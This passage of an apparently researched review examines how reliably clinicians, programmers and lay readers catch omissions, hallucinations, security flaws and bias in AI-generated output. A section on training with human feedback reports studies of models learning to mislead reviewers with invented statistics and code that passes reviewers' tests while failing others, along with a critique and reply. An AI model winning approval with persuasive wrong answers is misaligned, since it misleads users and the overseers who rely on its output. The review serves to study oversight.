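None of the three shows a clear gap between how often human reviewers miss omissions and how often they miss added or altered facts, although AI models that check notes are much worse at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tentatively conclude that human reviewers miss omissions, but no more often than other errors.

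Omissions may have been easier to find in the studies than they are in practice. Bedi and colleagues told clinicians to search the source for important content missing from the summary, which a doctor who receives a draft may not do. The two percentages from that study also measure different actions, highlighting a missing fact and rewriting a sentence, and highlighting takes less effort.

Omissions in the radiology reports were often detectable from the rest of the report. For example, one report in Shen and colleagues' paper describes thickened lining and fluid in the sinuses but concludes that the imaging study is normal. Even so, Fox and colleagues report that the 12 radiologists caught 61.8% of omissions on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%.

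The patient messages are the best test of the three, because missing advice leaves no such trace and the physicians had to supply it from their own knowledge. But there were only four errors, so the evidence does not refute the argument that omissions are harder to catch. It does show that false statements are not easy to catch either, even though they appear in the text.

### What the 50.4% figure means

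Fox and colleagues treat Bedi and colleagues' figure for omissions as an optimistic upper bound. The figure is an average over only three readers, who found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions without automated help. It is therefore weak evidence about clinicians in general, and an organization that relied on the third reader would miss far more omissions than one that relied on the first.

The clinicians marked an average of 33 source sentences per review as important and missing, and only 15.2% of these highlights matched the answer key. The source documents average 52 sentences in one collection and 115 in the other. Given how many of each the clinicians reviewed, 33 sentences is roughly a third of the text. Highlighting a third of the sentences at random would catch about a third of the omissions. The clinicians found half, which is better than chance but not by a wide margin.

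The clinicians may have been right about some of the other sentences. GPT-5 produced the answer key, using a human-written summary as a guide to what was important, and another writer might have kept different facts. When the researchers compared GPT-5's labels with those of two clinicians, they agreed slightly less than the two clinicians did with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.80 versus 0.85 for hospital stays and 0.66 versus 0.72 for consultations.

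Experts often disagree about whether something is missing from AI output, even when they are shown the possible omission. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that flags possible omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently reviewed the system's top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84, so about half of the confirmed omissions were confirmed by only one of them.

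In the Seoul study of discharge notes, the auditors found six omissions in the 50 drafts and looked for the same items in the notes that the six physicians had written by hand. The items were missing from 21 of 36 handwritten notes (58%). Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were not very important. It could also mean that physicians would not have noticed the gaps in a draft, since they left the same gaps themselves. Song and colleagues did not report whether the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, so either explanation is possible.

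Review can also create omissions. Three other emergency physicians rated the Seoul notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced. The unedited drafts scored slightly higher than the edited versions for completeness (4.34 against 4.23) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38), and lower for conciseness (3.98 against 4.23). The physicians who edited the drafts seem to have shortened them and removed some useful content. However, the differences are small, and the raters' agreement about correctness was low.

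Clinical notes repeat facts; of the 1,791 that Fox and colleagues mapped in their test notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. A draft can therefore omit the main statement of a fact, such as an examination finding, while a later section still refers to it. The remaining mention might alert a reviewer to the gap, or it might make the note seem complete. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on human detection of errors and found none for this kind of omission.

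### Lay readers, programmers and other professions

Readers without special training spot major fabrications more easily than subtle ones. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested this in January 2024 with 419 adults in the United States. Each participant read 18 GPT-3.5 answers to general questions, of which six were genuine, six contained a minor hallucination and six contained a major one. For example, when asked what color the sun is when seen from space, the model answered white in the genuine version, pale violet in the minor hallucination and neon green in the major one, which added that space agencies had kept the color secret.

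Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Answer | Average rating without a warning | Average rating with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning was a line under each answer stating that it might contain inaccurate information. It lowered ratings of the hallucinations slightly and left ratings of the genuine answers almost unchanged, which suggests that it helped people tell the two apart slightly better and didn't just make them more suspicious. With or without the warning, people rated minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale on average.

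These ratings don't measure how often people catch errors, because Nahar and colleagues did not ask participants to accept or reject an answer. An average of 3.29 could come from many unsure people or from a mix of firm believers and firm doubters. The researchers also asked the model to produce the false answers on purpose and to make the major ones noticeable, so the hallucinations a current model produces by accident may be harder to notice.

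In a software experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 29 of the 72 silent defects they met, or 40%, a rate similar to the medical ones. They left most of the defects unresolved even though they could check the output against the stated requirements, much as reviewers of the clinical summaries had something to compare them with. The measure is strict, because it would count a defect as missed even if a programmer noticed it but failed to repair it.

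None of these experiments tested lawyers checking a brief or analysts checking a financial report. Court cases over invented citations show that such errors sometimes escape review, but not how many others lawyers removed before filing. The medical rates may not apply to law or finance, since a lawyer can look up a citation and an analyst can recalculate a total, and either check would be more reliable than a doctor's memory of a conversation. An unfavorable precedent left out of a brief, or a liability left out of a report, is more like an omission from a clinical note, because the reviewer would have to know it existed to notice it was missing.

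## Reviewing output for harm and bias

Checking facts against a source often does not reveal harm, because every statement in a harmful text may be true.

A draft reply might tell a patient with a sore knee to try ibuprofen. Ibuprofen does relieve joint pain and the advice would suit most adults, but it could seriously injure someone with advanced kidney disease. To catch the danger, a reviewer has to compare the advice with the patient's chart, not just verify the sentence, and the chart may not mention the disease.

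A summary of a job candidate can also do harm without containing an error. Suppose a system accurately includes in a woman's summary that she spent a year out of work after having a child, but leaves similar gaps out of its summaries of men. The reviewer would have to compare her summary with the men's to see the discrimination, and may never read them side by side.

Generated code can do what its user asked for and still be insecure. In *Insecure by design?* (2026), Glas, Nirschl and colleagues show code that ChatGPT wrote to let people upload files to a website. The uploads work, but an attacker could overwrite other files on the server or upload a malicious program. Someone who tests the page by uploading a photo will see nothing wrong. According to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), attackers could exploit roughly half of the generated backends (the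 server sides of web applications) that worked correctly in a benchmark called BaxBench.

### How far people agree on what is harmful

Judgments of harm depend partly on what the reviewer knows about the reader. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann and Raveenthiran, 2025) compared safety ratings of identical AI answers from evaluators who knew the user's circumstances and evaluators who did not. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators without that knowledge rated the answers 5 out of 7 (safe), while those with it rated them 3 out of 7 (somewhat unsafe). The gap did not fully close when the prompt included details that users said they would disclose or that professionals considered relevant. A doctor checking a message to their own patient therefore has an advantage over someone checking answers for the general public.

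People reading the same text can also disagree about how much an error matters, as the radiologists did with the researchers who had planted errors in their reports.

Agreement can be much higher when reviewers have a specific list of faults to look for. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), two security researchers independently checked developers' programs against a list of known security mistakes and reached almost perfect agreement, with a kappa of 0.97. The list may not fully explain this result, because it is easier to judge whether a program encrypts a password file than whether a piece of advice is safe. A list also covers only the harms that somebody has already thought of.

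### Bias that appears only across many outputs

A reviewer can judge every output sensibly and still miss bias. Suppose an AI system summarizes 100 equally qualified candidates, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and rates each one out of 10. Every candidate deserves a 7, but the reviewer knows that such ratings are imprecise and accepts anything from 6 to 8.

| Rating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
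| 6 | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
| 7 | 20 candidates | 20 candidates |
| 8 | 20 candidates | 10 candidates |
| Average rating | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The reviewer approves all 100 summaries, and each approval is reasonable on its own. But if the employer interviews everyone with an 8, it will interview 40% of group A and only 20% of group B.

Random variation could produce some gap between two groups, so the next step is to calculate how large a gap chance could explain. The variance of the ratings within each group is about 0.57, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in averages of

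0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.57/50 + 0.57/50) ≈ 0.4 ± 0.3.

The interval excludes zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 summaries in the same proportions, the margin would be about 0.7, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Even a reviewer who remembered every summary from a week's work might not have seen enough to notice the bias.

Real candidates are not equally qualified, so a gap in average ratings could reflect a real difference between the groups. Reviewers can avoid this problem by changing only the details that signal a candidate's group. Wilson, Sim and colleagues did this while preparing a hiring experiment for *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They added names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, to résumés, then had three language models rank the résumés against job descriptions and counted each group's share of the top 10%. White candidates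 took about 83% of these places when competing with Black candidates. An employer could test generated summaries the same way, though the models here ranked résumés rather than writing about them.

The employer's choice of groups to compare also matters. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), an earlier simulation of résumé screening, found that some systems discriminated by gender and race, especially against Black men. Comparing all men with all women could hide such a disadvantage.

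### Do people correct biased advice?

Two large experiments tested whether people correct an AI system that favors one group of applicants. In both, the AI recommended applicants but generated no text for participants to review.

The larger study is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

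A group of 460 professionals chose without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Neither model had much influence on individual choices. Even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. But the advice still changed the overall outcome. Participants favored women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

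Participants thus often rejected the AI's advice without correcting its bias. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so an override could easily replace the model's bias with the participant's. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

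In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, people's choices matched the AI's bias much more closely. The researchers recruited 528 US adults online, without requiring hiring experience. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. A single choice therefore could not reveal bias, so the researchers looked for it across 1,526 scenarios.

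The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and based the moderate level of bias on the language models' rankings. The results below are for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often participants did (model estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
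| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices differed significantly from the AI's only when the bias was severe, and even then their choices shifted most of the way toward its recommendations. A low opinion of the AI did not fully protect participants from being swayed. When severely biased recommendations favored non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without AI.

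The designs of the two experiments probably explain much of the difference between a follow rate near 55% and an almost exact match. Wilson and colleagues made the qualified candidates nearly equal, so the recommendation could act as a tiebreaker, and they did not tell participants about the bias. In the European study, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose. The professionals were also warned and had money at stake. Human review did not reliably remove the AI's bias in either experiment.

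These results may not apply directly to generated summaries. A reviewer can see a recommendation and ignore it, but a summary also determines which facts the reviewer reads. A reviewer who relies on the summary would not know which facts it left out, though checking it against the full résumé might recover them.

### Security flaws in working code

Code reviewers may prefer a fix for reasons that have little to do with its security. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the choices of 79 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real vulnerabilities, participants chose between two AI-written patches. Besides correctness, they valued a clear explanation of the fix, and they favored patches that preserved what the program already did and looked easy to install.

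The researchers then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two patches. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human patch. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that the patches could fix the vulnerabilities, so the experiment didn't measure how often reviewers catch faulty ones. It still suggests a risk, because a language model can write a clear explanation for a patch that doesn't work.

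Evidence about missed flaws comes mainly from developers judging code they wrote with an AI assistant. Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and told them that security would count. One task was to connect a program securely to a server. All 44 programs connected, but none checked that the server's security certificate matched the server's name, so they would accept a valid certificate issued to a different server. An ordinary test would not expose the flaw, because the program connects to the right server.

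The other task was to let an application read a user's Gmail inbox. Copilot raised the number of working programs from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22, but none of the programs the researchers analyzed for either task was fully secure. Afterward, only 3 of the 44 developers disagreed that they had solved their Copilot task securely, compared with 8 for the task without it. Copilot's effect on these judgments was not statistically significant, so the main problem was that developers did not recognize insecure code, whether or not they used AI.

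*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a similar result from 14 coding sessions with AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit someone else's profile by changing the request. The other found a problem by asking the AI whether there were any further security concerns.

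In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (2025), Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task. In three of the four conditions, a rigged assistant similar to ChatGPT suggested MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords. Of the developers who received a notice that this suggestion was insecure, 32% still accepted it, often with confidence. They were deciding whether to use a suggestion in their own work, so the figure may not apply to someone reviewing a colleague's code.

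Experience and clear instructions both seem to help developers write secure code. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build part of a web application with free Gemini, paid Gemini or no AI. Security did not differ significantly between the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. In a study of 80 freelancers, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, found that a direct instruction to store passwords securely significantly improved security, with or without an instruction to use AI. Both studies tested how people write code, not how they review it, but reviewers might also benefit from knowing which flaw to look for.

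### Which harms a reviewer can find and which need counting

A reviewer who reads one output at a time can catch harm that is visible in the output or that they can infer from what they know. A doctor can remove advice to take ibuprofen if they remember the patient's kidney disease. A recruiter can reject a summary that openly counts a pregnancy against a candidate, and a programmer can spot a missing certificate check if they know the program needs one.

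To detect unequal treatment, an employer usually needs to record the AI's ratings and the candidates' groups, then compare average ratings and selection rates between groups. Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. If the gap in the worked example were 0.2 points instead of 0.4, it would take 400 summaries rather than 100 to detect it equally reliably. Real applications may never supply enough cases for a small employer or a small minority group, so tests with altered résumés are more useful in those situations.

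The employer should also compare the decisions people make after review. In the European experiment, participants remained biased by nationality even when the model ignored gender and nationality. An audit of that model's grades alone would have missed this.

Patterns across many outputs can make individual review easier. Once someone notices that all 44 programs lack the same certificate check, reviewers can look for it in every new program. Bias in ratings is harder to fix this way. In the worked example, every rating is within a point of the correct one, so a reviewer cannot single out a summary to reject. The employer would have to correct the system that produces the ratings or stop using them to decide whom to interview.

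## Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Many reviewers who approve a faulty output could have found the evidence against it. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study had the source text, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had a list of requirements. Researchers often attribute such misses to automation bias, a term from aviation research, but a reviewer can also accept a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to machines.

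### Automation bias and its rivals

A person who accepts a wrong answer shows automation bias only if they accepted it because a machine supplied it, and looked for or weighed less evidence than they otherwise would have. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes a similar description by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information or to think in complex ways about the information they have.

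Suppose a doctor approves an AI-drafted discharge letter that gives a dose of 50 mg when the correct dose is 25 mg. There are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Why the doctor approves 50 mg | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The doctor trusts the software and doesn't open the chart | The doctor opens the chart more often when told that a colleague wrote the same letter |
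| Confirmation bias | The doctor already believes the dose is 50 mg and favors evidence that fits | The doctor looks for evidence but becomes surer of the wrong dose, even if the belief began as their own guess |
| Anchoring | The first number the doctor sees pulls their own estimate toward it | The doctor estimates a higher dose after seeing 50 mg than after seeing 10 mg, even when told that the number is random |
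| Plain misinformation | A source that seems credible has given the doctor a false statement | The doctor accepts the error equally often from software, a colleague or a textbook |
| Lack of knowledge | The doctor doesn't know the right dose | Doctors who see no draft make the same mistake just as often |

Several of these causes can operate at once. For example, a doctor who knows little about a drug has more reason to rely on the software. An experiment that only compares correct and incorrect AI output cannot show which of them led a reviewer to accept a wrong answer.

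### The Qazi trial and the reply to it

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes the best-known trial of automation bias with a language model. The randomized trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

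Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional resources and recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers gave 22 physicians access to recommendations without errors and the other 22 access to recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

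Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

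These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's first choice was correct in about

2 × 76.1% − 90.5% = 61.7%

of the cases with errors. On that assumption, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by almost 29 points where it appeared, but physicians still reached the right diagnosis more often than not.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source misleads people. A physician might do just as badly after reading the same mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's note. The trial aimed to measure automation bias, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify*, but all the planted errors came from ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether it mattered that the source was a machine.

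Researchers could settle this by adding a control group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, from a supposed human colleague. If that group did as badly as the ChatGPT group, the reply would be right. If it did better, the gap would measure the machine's extra influence. The researchers would have to tell both groups that their source had the same track record, because it is reasonable to trust a more accurate source more. They would also have to record how often participants consulted other resources, since automation bias implies that people search less. If scores varied as much as they did in the original trial, two groups totaling about 120 physicians would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

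The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, which may itself have raised scores. Measuring how much harm the errors did would require a group that received no advice. If unaided physicians would have averaged 75%, for instance, most of the gap would come from the help that the group with flawed advice missed.

Some other evidence favors the reply. In Iannone and colleagues' study of two security patches, most participants ignored the false claim that a person had written one of them, though both patches worked. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* describes experiments in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. It attributes this to confirmation bias caused by the suggestions, which could happen whatever their source.

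It's also uncertain how much doctors defer to language models in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. But a doctor who accepts a correct assessment may write the same note as one who reaches it alone, so the result does not show what these doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

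### Searching for evidence and finding support

Reviewers can search for evidence and still end up more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers chose topics that most participants would know little about, namely contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

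In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They estimated the probability of each answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and then estimated again. They could not use the internet. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. That answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them (37.5%) were right in that case. Participants showed some discernment, since the odds they gave to the model's answer rose on average about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

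Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Offering a £6 bonus for effective questioning made no significant difference.

The researchers examined what participants had done in the 72 successful conversations. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer. Another 12 involved things like clicking the wrong option by mistake, already knowing the answer or learning nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or did both. So participants overcame a wrong answer by questioning the model in only about 21% of the 192 cases.

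The researchers had suggested that participants ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, or present each option as a separate true-or-false question. They had also suggested restarting the conversation, because the model tended to make later replies consistent with an earlier mistake.

The most successful questioner had unusually long exchanges with the model. When GPT-3.5 imitated this person's approach on 72 similar questions, it scored 84.9%, compared with 75% when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues think the longer exchanges gave the model more chances to correct itself, and they doubt that the person judged its claims in an especially original way. Looking for contradictions would also fail with a model that is consistently wrong.

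Participants in the second study had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They estimated the probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

The guidance did not help. Participants with it averaged 73% and those without it 74%. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would point a nonexpert in a useful direction.

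Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened when the researchers paid them $15 for each correct answer. Because participants did search, confirmation bias explains this better than automation bias. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims.

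One of the Lojban questions illustrates how that could happen. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 correctly explained that the opening words of both translations meant "At the funeral, I". Anyone who looked this up would find that GPT-4 was right, but this wouldn't help them choose, because the translations differed only in using *klaku* (to weep) or *krixa* (to cry out).

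Ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw them, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106, and two scored 50.0% and 58.3%, lower than almost all of them. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved people's scores closer to its own 75%, raising those of weak researchers and lowering those of strong ones. This is only a suggestion, because the group had just ten people and they were not assigned to it at random.

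It is also unclear why the top two scorers did so well. In one screen recording the researchers transcribed, a participant went straight to the difference between the two options by searching for *klaku* and *krixa* together and opening a dictionary entry for *krixa*. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 72 recordings from the top two, but it did no better on new questions than when they asked it directly. Neither person had to reject a wrong AI answer, so their scores reflect research skill more than reviewing skill.

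### Training on human approval

Some wrong answers are harder to reject because of how developers train the model. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the possibility that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but it found no study that tested this directly. Training could also make wrong answers more convincing even to reviewers who search for errors as hard as ever.

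Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose that c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that people approve, and w is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

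approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × w.

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more persuasive. If raters cannot tell correct answers from persuasive wrong ones, the training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, using two small models that are now old. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. For the passages, the researchers tried one reward model based on judgments of similar answers and another based on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing two easy tests, which roughly matched how the students judged programs.

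In all three setups, people approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The catch rates are for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A reviewer who was only 50% sure of an answer is counted as not approving it.

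The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests reviewers wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and used the full three minutes for passages from either model, so reduced effort does not explain the lower catch rates.

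A later test casts doubt on the passage results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that Wen and colleagues' software had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o rated about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

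When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward and did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether reviewers would still find the remaining wrong answers more convincing. The programming setup also cut off some inputs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

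Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that shortened inputs are common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also said they withheld the passage from the reward model to mimic people who have no time to check a long source.

Given that defense, the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, but it is still useful evidence of what can happen when the people or systems judging answers during training cannot check them. A further result from Wen and colleagues supports this reading. When they rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

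### When expertise protects a reviewer

Subject knowledge helps most when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot when they ended up right (4.5 on average) than when they ended up wrong (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

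One possible explanation is that people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. The pattern does not prove this, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. If this explanation is right, people's advantage came from their own knowledge and will shrink as models answer more questions correctly.

Experience can reduce the influence of wrong advice without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating of how suspicious each image looked, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the ratings, and the test involved no generated text. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

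With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Wrong suggestions therefore often swayed even the very experienced. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the same radiologists did well with correct suggestions, although those suggestions may have helped them.

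Evidence about expertise and language models is more limited. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared 42 intermediate and senior physicians and found no significant difference in how much a model helped the two groups. The study may have been too small to detect one.

A medical qualification gave little protection against accepting wrong answers in experiments with an unfamiliar disease. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients. A supposed AI system, which classified patients but generated no text, had labeled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and physicians could discover this because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

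| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 out of 100 | 67.6 out of 100 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 out of 100 | 47.2 out of 100 |
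| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled as highly sensitive and thought it worked better for them. In the second, they also thought a useless drug worked. Physicians' attitudes toward AI, measured only in the first experiment, had no significant effect on whom they treated.

In the first experiment, following the labels made them look accurate. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them received an effective drug. A physician who counted recoveries would think the labels were right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only. In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did, so following the labels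 didn't make them look accurate, but they had just as much influence.

The results do not establish that the physicians deferred to the labels because they came from AI. The same researchers found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, which did not explicitly describe the labels as AI-based. Neither version compared AI labels with identical ones from a person. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the system was experimental. The physicians' final ratings of the drug are harder to defend, because by then each physician had seen the outcomes of 60 patients.

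## What checking costs in time and attention

Even a reviewer who knows the subject and distrusts the draft has limited time to check it. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this demand the verification burden in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay that the Kansas Press Association republished. She links the term to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems, which defines it as the workload, time and mental effort that checking takes, along with the work of organizing it.

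### How checking differs from writing

It is harder for a reviewer to know when to stop than for a writer, who can usually tell when a text is finished or good enough. The reviewer doesn't know whether the draft contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Suppose a doctor has compared eight of the ten facts in a discharge letter with the chart and found them all correct. The last two are probably right too, but the doctor can't be sure without checking them, and even checking all ten would not reveal a fact that the letter leaves out.

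Finding an error also makes the job longer, because the reviewer has to correct it and then check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake in an AI's suggestion when the fix took more work. Staying motivated is also harder when checking than when writing, because an hour of checking may produce no visible progress and only confirm that nothing was wrong.

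Review can use up much of the time that AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, analyzes figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to grade an AI's attempt. If reviewing takes as long as grading, experts who fully review the AI's work can finish a task at most about 3.7 times as fast (404/109) as they would alone, even if the AI answers instantly and never makes a mistake.

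### When a full check pays

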